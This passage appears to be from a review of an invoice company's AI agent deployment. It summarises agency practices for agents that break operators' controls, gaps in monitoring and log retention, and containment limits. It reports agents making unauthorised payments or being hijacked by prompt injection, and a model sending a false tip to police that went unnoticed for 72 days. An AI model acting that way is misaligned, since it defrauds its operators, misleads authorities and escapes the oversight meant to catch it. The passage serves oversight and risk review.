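Also in October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for incidents in which agents break their operators' controls. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though companies that use agents may apply them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an unauthorised payment can count as such an incident, but an action caused by prompt injection doesn't, because the agencies treat it as instructed. If the invoice company copied this definition into its incident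 form, it could fail to count hijackings.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out another problem, which is that the monitoring in the practices leaves out login and permission records, which the agents don't write themselves. The piece also argues for keeping logs long enough, and cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police and that went unnoticed for 72 days. The writer has a product to sell, but the point about logs is sound. A reviewer should compare how long the company keeps its logs with the longest time it thinks an incident could go unnoticed.

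The NCSC also advises, as DIGIT reports, that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The invoice company fails on containment as long as it can lose $24 million in one day. Even with the cap, a reviewer could reasonably insist on starting with a pilot of perhaps 20 long-standing suppliers and a limit of $50,000 a day, and on raising the limit only after the clerks have found the seeded errors.
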